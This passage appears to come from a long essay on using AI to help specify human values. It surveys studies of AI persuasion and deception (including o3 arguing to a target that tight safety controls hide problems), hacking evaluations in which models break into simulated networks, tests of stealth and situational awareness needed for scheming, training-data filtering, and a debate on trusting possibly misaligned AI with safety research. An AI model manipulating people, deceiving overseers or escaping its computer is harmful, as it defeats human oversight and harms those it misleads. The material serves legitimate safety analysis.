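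A small mistake could turn an AI that understands human values into one that works against them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider an AI whose developers accidentally reverse the sign of its goal. If the goal is to solve abstract puzzles, the AI becomes useless, but if the goal contains an accurate account of what people value, the AI might seek whatever they most want to avoid. Outsiders could also try to control an AI that has such an account by threatening the things people value. Kumar and Garrabrant add that detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer, or might contain agents with their own aims, though they think human models make such agents only slightly more likely.

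An AI that helps specify human values has another reason to know how to mislead people. To work out what people would want without the systematic errors that Yudkowsky complained of in human ratings, it has to learn what those errors are, including which wordings sway people. The same knowledge would be useful for manipulating them.

Garrabrant later changed his mind about which kind of closeness matters most. In a February 2021 conversation with Shah, he said he now meant how hard it is for an overseer to tell the two apart by looking inside the system. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is manipulating someone or legitimately helping them. The easiest rule to enforce would therefore be one against all thinking about people, which would rule out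 value specification even by a harmless system.

Shah agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He also disagreed about where human models come from, arguing that systems can model people to any degree, depending mainly on the task rather than on who trains them. He thought developers could use amplification to build an AI that is very good at physics and knows little about people. Garrabrant objected that in amplification, people usually judge how the AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and that these judgments contain a lot of information about the judges.

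Shah accepted this. He guessed that judging the AI's methods might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. In a system for sales or marketing, it might add only 1%, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people. Specifying values also requires much of this knowledge, so developers who are worried about human models gain very little by changing how they train a values assistant.

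### The cost of doing without a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on AI that works without human models, rather than a ban, and they listed reasons why it would be difficult. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who set it. Imitating human thinking may be the best way to do many tasks. The main difficulty is that people would have to turn everything they want into tasks that a machine can carry out without understanding people, since a superintelligent theorem prover would not lead to a good future just by existing.

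One reply used bits to measure how much usefulness an AI loses without a human model. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours the AI might choose, so picking out one of about a million takes 20 bits. An instruction to prefer plans with few side effects supplies only a few of these. An AI that gets nearly all 20 right must know a great deal about what people want, whether or not its developers call that knowledge a human model. On this account, an AI without a human model is just less useful. That may be acceptable in engineering, but the missing bits are what value specification is meant to produce.

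Garrabrant suggested instead using an AI that knows only science and engineering to make some safer method possible. His deliberately silly example was to turn Jupiter into a computer, invent a way to scan brains and let an enormous number of simulated people work on the problem. He agreed that this postpones the question of values, because somebody still has to "get the human values into the future". Shah thought such an AI would be safer than one trained on human feedback as long as it was only somewhat more capable than people, since it would not know enough about them to betray them successfully. He found it more frightening at much higher levels of capability, because it might learn about people very quickly once it had a reason to, and nobody would have trained it to help them.

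Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether to model people, and then do it either very well or not at all. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models learn from human writing, so any language model that helps specify human values will already have a model of people unless somebody has removed that knowledge.

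### Knowing what persuades and being disposed to use it

A good psychotherapist knows which remarks would make a client dependent on her, and she uses that knowledge to avoid them. An AI that asks people about their values similarly needs to know which questions push them towards an answer, so that it can ask neutral ones. Both jobs therefore require some knowledge of how to manipulate people, and the client's concern is whether the therapist uses that knowledge against him.

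This is a good reply to the claim that an AI with a model of humans will inevitably manipulate people. But it doesn't show that the AI is too weak to be dangerous, so the dispute shifts from the AI's abilities to its motives.

A system's motives may also affect its abilities. Manipulating people helps with almost any goal, so an AI that pursues goals and can teach itself new skills has a reason to learn manipulation even if its developers left it out. One researcher who made this point suggested building a detector that makes the AI drop the thought whenever it manipulates someone or considers doing so. He believed people could build a detector that mostly works, but that a perfect one might be impossible.

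Experimenters can measure disposition and ability separately. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines "propensity" as how often an AI's messages contain manipulative cues, and "efficacy" as how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the AI, compared with people who only read information cards. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Developers need both measures because a model might use many manipulative cues that don't work, or change people's minds without using any.

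### How AI out-argued champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasive ability of AI models and skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

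The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

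Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote, so these results support the critics less strongly than they would if the advantage came from a superior understanding of people. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the average number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

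The restriction limited how much the AI could write but not what it knew about people. At human speed, that knowledge made it about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, which is impressive but not superhuman insight into people. The result also suggests a safeguard for value specification: making assistants write short messages slowly. The drawback is that people who talked to the restricted AI said they learned less and found its arguments weaker.

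False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which is the worst finding for anyone who relies on human approval. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). These people were in much the same position as the judges in the calculation, with a high $f$. But they were members of the public without time to check anything, whereas judges of a specification could take months. Knowledge also seems to help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

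When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If people approve a specification only once, just after talking to the assistant that wrote it, a temporary effect is enough to do damage. They could reduce the danger by voting again a year later, though this would help less if they kept talking to the assistant in the meantime. The study did not test repeated conversations.

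### Persuading people without finding out what they want

"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether an AI needs theory of mind to persuade. They used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals.

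Each proposal has three effects, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows them all, and the target is missing four. If the target learns two particular facts, he will choose the persuader's proposal, but if he learns everything he will choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and cares about, and then reveal the right facts and no others. Revealing facts at random rarely works. With two facts that help, two that ruin the attempt and five that make no difference, a persuader who picks $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

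$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, at six facts.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it persuaded the program 65% of the time, compared with 22% for people. When they had to find these out by asking, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than guessing, and people succeeded 29% of the time. People asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts.

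Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with real people who followed their own preferences. Without being told those preferences, o3 now succeeded 43% of the time, about as often as human persuaders. It asked very few questions and gave many facts. In one conversation from the experiments with people, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, seemingly to change what the target valued.

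To help specify values, an AI would have to do something close to asking people what they care about and using their answers. Here o3 was bad at that but good at persuasion. The two skills are separable to some extent, but this doesn't help people who want to use AI for value specification, because a model that can persuade people without understanding them is dangerous before it can help with their values. Avoiding work on values would not avoid the danger either, because a general language model can acquire much of its power to persuade without that work.

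One result supports the critics' claim about $w$. When the researchers gave o3 the answers to a survey of the target's preferences, its success rate with real people rose from 43% to 94%. An assistant that had worked on someone's values would already have that kind of information. The evidence is weak, because the two rates come from only 23 and 18 games. The difference also stops being statistically significant when the researchers relax their rules for excluding games. Among human targets with assigned preferences, the rise was smaller, from 51% to 66%, and could have been due to chance.

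Moore and colleagues don't claim to know why o3 did so badly when it had to ask. It may not represent other minds as people do, or it may have trouble planning over many steps. It may also be unused to dealing with an unhelpful program, since it was trained mostly on cooperative conversation. A newer model could well overcome this weakness, which would make it a better helper and probably a better manipulator too.

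### Understanding a false belief and causing one

Persuasion can be honest, so a test of deception has to measure whether a model can make someone believe something false. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this without any conversation. They gave six AI models control of a simulated building, such as a hotel or a hospital, and told the models what each character should end up believing. For example, a model could make Olivia believe that the clock is still in the cupboard by letting her see it there, sending her out of the room and then moving it. Harder tasks required one character to have a false belief about what another believed.

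Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about what everybody believed. Their counts therefore make it possible to compare how often a model understood a situation with how often it could create one. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

| Model | Answered every question about the beliefs | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
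| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The Gemini and Claude models in the table understood false beliefs about as well as GPT-5 did but were much worse at causing them. This is the best evidence here that understanding people does not automatically bring the ability to mislead them. Relying on this difference would be risky, though, because GPT-5 showed no gap between understanding false beliefs and causing them. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have helped. If so, developers could give a model the ability to deceive people without teaching it anything new about them, and a test of its understanding would not reveal the change.

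GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who did the tasks by dragging objects and characters around a screen. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues call this gap a good sign for alignment, but it was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

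Real deception is much harder than this game. The characters went wherever the models sent them and had no reason to be suspicious. The models did not have to hide their purpose or keep a story consistent for weeks. A model probably needs to be able to succeed at this game to deceive an overseer, but that ability is far from enough.

None of these experiments measured moral judgment in the same models, so they can't show whether it rises together with persuasion or deception. Researchers could find out by giving a series of models two tests. One would compare a model's predictions with the decisions that real groups of citizens reach after deliberating, as Leike proposed. The other would measure how often the model can get careful judges to approve a bad proposal. Comparing the scores would show how fast the danger grows as models improve, but not whether knowledge of values causes it, because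 a better model tends to be better at everything. To isolate $w$, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in what they know about people's values.

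## How unevenly AI skills develop, and whether the profile can be shaped

GPT-5 and the Claude models were about equally good at understanding false beliefs, but GPT-5 was much better at causing them. Gaps like this support the main reply to the critics, which is that developers might find or build a system with the useful skills but not the dangerous ones.

### Three claims about unevenness

The reply combines three claims: that AI skills are uneven today, that they will still be uneven when systems can do the harder parts of value specification, and that the useful skills will then be ahead of the dangerous ones. Few people dispute the first claim, but it doesn't imply the other two.

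A gap that exists today can close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can do work on values that would take a person 16 hours, but can keep up a deception for only two hours. The useful skill leads by a factor of eight, which is three doublings. Suppose also that the useful skill doubles every eight months and the dangerous one every four. If $L$ is the lead in doublings, and $T_u$ and $T_d$ are the two doubling times, the lead disappears after

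$$t = \frac{L}{1/T_d - 1/T_u}$$

months, which is 24 months here. By then the AI can do either kind of task for 128 hours. If the hardest work on values takes longer than that, which seems likely, the lead will be gone before anyone can use it for that work.

A lasting gap between skills can also favour the wrong skill. An AI that excels at breaking into computers but is incompetent at philosophy would be a very poor assistant for specifying values. The o3 model had a mild version of this problem when it persuaded people well without finding out what they wanted.

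### How much one general factor explains

Researchers can measure how strongly different AI skills are correlated by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number for each model predicts most of its scores. Psychologists call such a number a general factor. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores.

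The share for AI is usually higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75%, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026. He found 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. A simple formula shows why the number is so high. If every pair among $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the largest component's share is

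$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Zhu's average correlation was 0.79, which gives 81% for twelve benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a smaller share, about half, across 39 benchmarks. It had to estimate many missing scores, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Part of the general factor comes from differences in when models were released. Epoch AI's page on benchmark correlations cites a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Zhu removed the trend due to release dates, the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. He had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported that the prediction failed because the fall was 14.9.

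Zhu also tried to predict each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. With linear methods, which were the most accurate overall, his predictions were slightly better when he used several factors instead of one general factor, but with methods based on decision trees, they were worse. So there is probably more than one ability to measure, but the extra ones don't improve the predictions much.

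Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models for reasoning. The later figure comes from four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. Zhu still found one dominant factor in a larger sample from 2026, though on different benchmarks.

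It matters a great deal why one factor dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that are good at everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

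Epoch AI found a small sign of the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at tasks that involve acting on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. Epoch AI says the component is only borderline statistically significant and calls the evidence weak.

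If an AI's mix of skills depends on what developers choose to train, they could build a model that is strong at moral reasoning and weak at acting on its own. But they could also build the opposite, and they have a commercial reason to make models better at acting on their own, because customers pay for agents. Epoch AI found only one tilt in models' skills, towards acting on a computer, and an AI would also need that skill to escape from the computer it runs on.

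Even when scores on two tests are highly correlated, some models do well on one and not the other. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.79, about one in ten models that score one standard deviation above average on one test will score below average on the other. A developer with many models to choose from might find a suitably uneven one, if deception is related to other skills in the way that benchmarks are related to each other. Nobody has shown that it is, because these benchmark collections test things like science, coding and following instructions, and none of the analyses measures deception or moral judgment separately.

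The correlation between deception and value reasoning can't show whether a safe and useful region exists. In the earlier example with invented scores, the correlation was exactly 1 both when deception grew 0.6 times as fast as value reasoning, which left a wide region, and when it grew equally fast, which left none. A single general factor would make the profile hard to change, but that profile could still be safe.

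The growth rates in that example are also hard to measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Saying that one skill is growing 0.6 times as fast as another therefore means little unless both are measured in sensible units. The order in which models pass particular thresholds is better evidence because it doesn't depend on units.

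### Mathematics, long tasks and hacking

In mathematics, AI went from weak to excellent in little more than a year. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of its hardest research-level problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the collection too easy to measure further progress, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

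AI models also improved quickly at long tasks. METR, a research non-profit, measures software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Its estimate was about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview the following spring. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Skill at long tasks could make an AI more dangerous, because taking over or keeping up a deception would be a long task.

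The best-documented dangerous skill is hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on tasks such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published a year later, reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

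AISI also found that the pace was increasing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done much better than even that trend predicted. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Yet Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours. Six tasks is a small sample, but the models were already at the limit of what the test could measure.

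OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which "Critical" is the highest. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. Seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The company's research systems sit behind two other separately managed parts of the network. Traffic is encrypted or signed, and administrators use a dedicated computer. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI gave each model a computer with access to the network but no password, and asked it to recover a stored form of the password that controls the research systems.

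AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

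AISI made the test easier in several ways. It switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections didn't work in the simulation, and no human or AI defender responded to the attack. It also misconfigured a router, which let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with more money or better tools (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

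The failed forecast is as worrying as the attack for anyone who hopes to stop at a chosen level of capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The people who built the test knew the subject as well as anyone and had months of data on a rising trend. A developer who relied on a similar forecast to stay below the danger threshold would have crossed it unexpectedly.

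All-or-nothing tests make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, since $0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. Real models can retry a step, so the jump would be less sharp, but a moderate improvement in reliability can still take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding.

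Lasting deception is probably similar, because an AI has to keep its story consistent through many conversations and one slip may expose it. Its score for successful deception could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Until the score rose, a wide gap between useful and dangerous skills would look reassuring.

### Stealth and situational awareness

An AI might escape its computer by hacking, but it needs other skills to deceive its overseers. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues tested models from early 2025 for two skills they consider necessary for scheming, which means knowingly and secretly pursuing a goal that the developers didn't intend. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's circumstances,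 and to use the conclusions. The models passed two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven situational awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that none had a worrying level of either skill.

If scheming requires these skills, tests like this can show that a model isn't dangerous in this way even when nobody knows its aims. The tests work only if the model tries its best, but a model that can't evade an overseer probably can't fake its results cleverly either. These tests are the most direct evidence that useful skills can come first. In early 2025, models could already give sensible answers to everyday moral questions and help groups find common ground, but they were still poor at evading oversight.

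But these results are from early 2025, about when AISI first saw any model complete an expert-level hacking task. Hacking tests from then would have been just as reassuring, yet within 20 months the Astra models had broken into Zero Energy. Stealth may have improved more slowly than hacking, but these results can't show that.

The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has since made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", a kind of threshold for significant risks that may appear before the severe ones. Google can still release a model that reaches this level if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it harmful. Under bounded amplification, developers would instead have to stop once a model had these skills.

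### Which skills came first

The table puts the main results in order and adds those on common ground, moral questions and persuasion.

| When | Result | Mainly useful or dangerous for value specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DeepMind releases the model that later helps groups agree on statements | Useful |
| 2023 | GPT-4 gives sensible answers to everyday moral questions | Useful |
| Early 2025 | Models fail most tests of stealth and situational awareness | Dangerous skill still weak |
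| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network | Dangerous |
| Up to May 2026 | AI out-persuades champion debaters | Dangerous |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and nearly completes FrontierMath Tier 4 | Both |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models break into a hardened network | Dangerous |
| No result yet | AI resolves conflicts between values through long reflection | Useful |

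For the easier jobs, the useful skills came several years before the dangerous ones. An organisation that only wanted help finding common ground could have used a 2022 model, which had little ability to hack. For the hardest jobs, the dangerous skills seem to have come first. AI reached the Critical level in hacking before anyone had devised a good test of philosophical competence, let alone shown that a model would pass it. The lack of evidence for that competence may only reflect the lack of a test, but people can't use a skill safely if they can't tell whether a system has it.

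The mathematics result also weakens the hope that AI would become superhuman at mathematics long before it became dangerous, leaving people time to use it. GPT-6 Astra came close to completing the hardest problems in FrontierMath in the same month that OpenAI put it at the Critical level for hacking, so there was hardly any interval between the two. But FrontierMath doesn't measure everything mathematicians do, and hacking is a different skill from deception, so there might still be an interval before AI can deceive careful overseers.

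A general model that reasons well enough to help with the difficult questions about human values is likely to be a good hacker already, because it is a good programmer. Companies sell models that write software, and AISI notes that hacking and software engineering are related. Hacking should otherwise be the easiest dangerous skill to leave out, since an assistant doesn't need it to help specify values.

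Safeguards could still keep such a model below the danger threshold. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody monitoring it, whereas a values assistant could work in a laboratory with active defenders and no internet connection. A model that is good at hacking needs those safeguards even if everyone agrees that its job is to answer questions about ethics.

### Speeding up the useful skills

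If the default order is wrong, developers might be able to change it. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny propose speeding up the development of skills that safety research needs, so that AI can take over this research before it passes more dangerous milestones. They think the AI would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual problems. Handing the work to a less capable AI would be safer, so they want to develop these skills without raising general capability much. They acknowledge that some general speed-up may be unavoidable.

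Conceptual reasoning matters most for value specification. One project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aims to measure and improve models' reasoning about questions that have no known correct answers to check against, with philosophy as its standard example. Whether an evolutionary debunking argument should change someone's values is one such question.

The plan's success depends on how much the work speeds up the dangerous skills as well. Let $W$ be the number of months between the arrival of the useful skill and the arrival of the dangerous one, negative if danger comes first. Suppose the work brings the useful skill forward by $a$ months and the dangerous one by a fraction $\sigma$ of that. The new interval is

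$$W' = W + a(1 - \sigma)$$

Suppose danger would come six months before the useful skill, so $W = -6$, and the work brings the useful skill forward by 12 months. If a quarter of that speed-up spills over, the useful skill arrives three months before the danger. If three quarters spill over, danger still comes first by three months, and nine months sooner than it would have without the work.

Critics of the proposal argued in 2026 that $\sigma$ is likely to be large. Models' poor judgment and unreliability on tasks without clear answers also hold back AI research, so progress on these weaknesses would help people build stronger systems. Even narrow improvements tend to spread to other skills. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics. Asking models to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get better answers, led towards reasoning models.

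The critics also object that if danger comes sooner, people will have less time to campaign for a pause, find better alignment methods or develop ways to verify what others are doing with their computers. And they doubt that lack of skill will be the main obstacle to safety research, because conceptual reasoning may improve anyway as models grow, whereas nobody yet knows how to make models reliably honest. They think people who want to hand research over to AI would do better to work on its motives directly.

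They grant that philosophy is a better candidate than most skills, because being good at it probably helps less with building AI. But they question whether anyone can be good at philosophy without being good at messy conceptual thinking in general. They would change their minds if someone showed them examples of developers improving narrow skills in language models with methods that had no wider use.

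The Habermas Machine may be one such example, because its specially trained 2022 model seems to have written better group statements than a newer, larger model without that training. Nothing suggests that the training also made the older model better at hacking or AI research. So for the easier jobs, developers seem able to improve a useful skill without improving dangerous ones. DeepMind could do this because it had people's approval ratings to train on. Such ratings would help much less with the philosophical jobs, where useful skills most need to develop faster than dangerous ones.

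### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to hold back a dangerous skill by removing the relevant text from the training data. In the best-known success, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the rest. They used a list of telltale terms to flag documents and a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

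The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This is good evidence that developers can shape a profile deliberately, at least for specialised knowledge and in fairly small models.

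Filtering works partly because dangerous biology is rare and easy to recognise. Suppose that a collection of a billion documents contains a million on dangerous biology, and that a filter catches 99% of them. The filter misses 10,000 and removes only about a thousandth of the collection. Now suppose that 600 million of the documents reveal something about what people want, fear or believe. The same filter would miss six million of those and remove more than half of the collection. These numbers are invented, but text that reveals something about people is common, and includes novels, news, arguments and product reviews. A filter strict enough to make a model ignorant of human psychology would leave it little ordinary language to learn from, and would also remove what the model needs to help with values.

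A narrower filter might still be worthwhile. Developers could keep novels and moral philosophy in the training data but leave out manuals on manipulation, discussions of how AI could evade its overseers, and descriptions of the safety tests that models face. This might lower the model's situational awareness without hurting its judgment about values, since it would still learn a lot about people. But the model would be less suited to checking whether a specification could withstand a much stronger system, because that requires thinking about how such a system might get around the rules.

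Filtering also leaves two gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A values assistant would read people's opinions, objections and life stories, so it would learn about its readers in detail no matter how carefully its developers had filtered its training data. A strong model may also work out what it was never told. The Astra models found their way through Zero Energy by experimenting, without a planted route, and a model with that ability might learn how its overseers think by watching how they respond.

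Filtering may still be more useful as an experiment than as a safeguard, because researchers could use it to test whether knowing people's values makes a model more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues showed how to make pairs of models that differ in their knowledge of biology. Researchers could similarly train two small models on the same text, but remove most of what people have written about their moral views from one model's copy. If the model trained on the full text were much better at predicting what citizens decide after deliberating, but no better at getting judges to approve bad proposals, that would be real evidence that the two skills are separable. The experiment would cost little compared with training a leading model, though the result might not hold for larger models.

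## Whether help from an untrusted system can be used

If developers can't separate the useful skills from the dangerous ones, people who want help with the harder questions about values will have to get it from a system that could do serious damage. Whether they should accept that help depends on whether the objection is right that they can't presume the system shares their aims and that its help is useless unless they trust it.

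### Rogero and Greenblatt on good-enough alignment

In October 2025 Joe Rogero, a critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, argued about this with Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the proposal to speed up the skills that safety research needs. Rogero was responding to a thought experiment in which Greenblatt imagined developers having AIs that surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy. These AIs are also aligned well enough with their developers' intentions that people can hand the safety work over to them.

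Rogero thought that this much competence, at the speed of a language model, might be enough to take over the world. He also argued that such AIs would notice any difference between their aims and people's. Human instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, which an AI has to settle. Conflicts are so common that an AI told to ask a person about each one would never get anything done, and one told to ask only about the important ones would have to judge which those were. An AI that judged this well would be good at reconciling competing aims, and Rogero expected it to apply the same skill to its own aims. Its job would also require it to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs.

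Greenblatt agreed that such AIs would come to understand their own motives better as they worked, but he asked why Rogero assumed those motives would be bad. He thought it reasonably likely that the AIs would not scheme even then, perhaps without much special effort from developers, though he considered scheming more likely in them than in weaker systems.

Rogero argued that the plan to have an AI solve alignment implies that the AI will have bad aims, because if people knew how to build a powerful AI without them, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. He added that developers can train AIs to be competent but not to be good, and that current language models have the wrong goals to the extent that they have any.

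Greenblatt replied that people sometimes justify pessimism by how hard it would be to align a wildly superhuman AI directly. He agreed that this would be hard, but thought it might be much easier to align an AI only just capable enough to take over the research. Rogero asked whether he meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values, even on reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition. Greenblatt said he meant something much weaker. The AI has to pursue the aims people intend while it does safety research and manages the situation, which includes some willingness to be corrected and a real effort on tasks that nobody can easily check.

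Greenblatt and Rogero agree about a good deal, and neither defends the simplest version of the proposal, in which one harmless system does all the safety work. Greenblatt said that AIs trusted with all of that work could, almost by definition, seize power if they were misaligned. But he claims that people can keep weaker AIs under control and still get a lot of labour out of them, which would help people align the next, more capable ones. Rogero doubts that an AI can make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically dangerous.

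Much of the remaining disagreement is about the value of partial success. Rogero thinks that improving an AI's alignment does almost nothing to make greater capability safer until the problem is nearly solved. Greenblatt thinks that a lot of imperfect work can greatly reduce the risk. In a related discussion, a defender of this approach guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic thought this too optimistic because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

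Evidence could decide between them. If Greenblatt is right, researchers should be able to make a model follow people's intentions more reliably, and the improvement should last when the model gets unfamiliar work and when a more capable model replaces it. If Rogero is right, the improvement should keep disappearing as models become more capable. The kind of work left also matters. Another participant compared alignment to a dig that might be sand all the way down, which enough workers could clear however much there was, or might hit bedrock, which no number of workers with shovels could get through.

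### Whether the plan is circular

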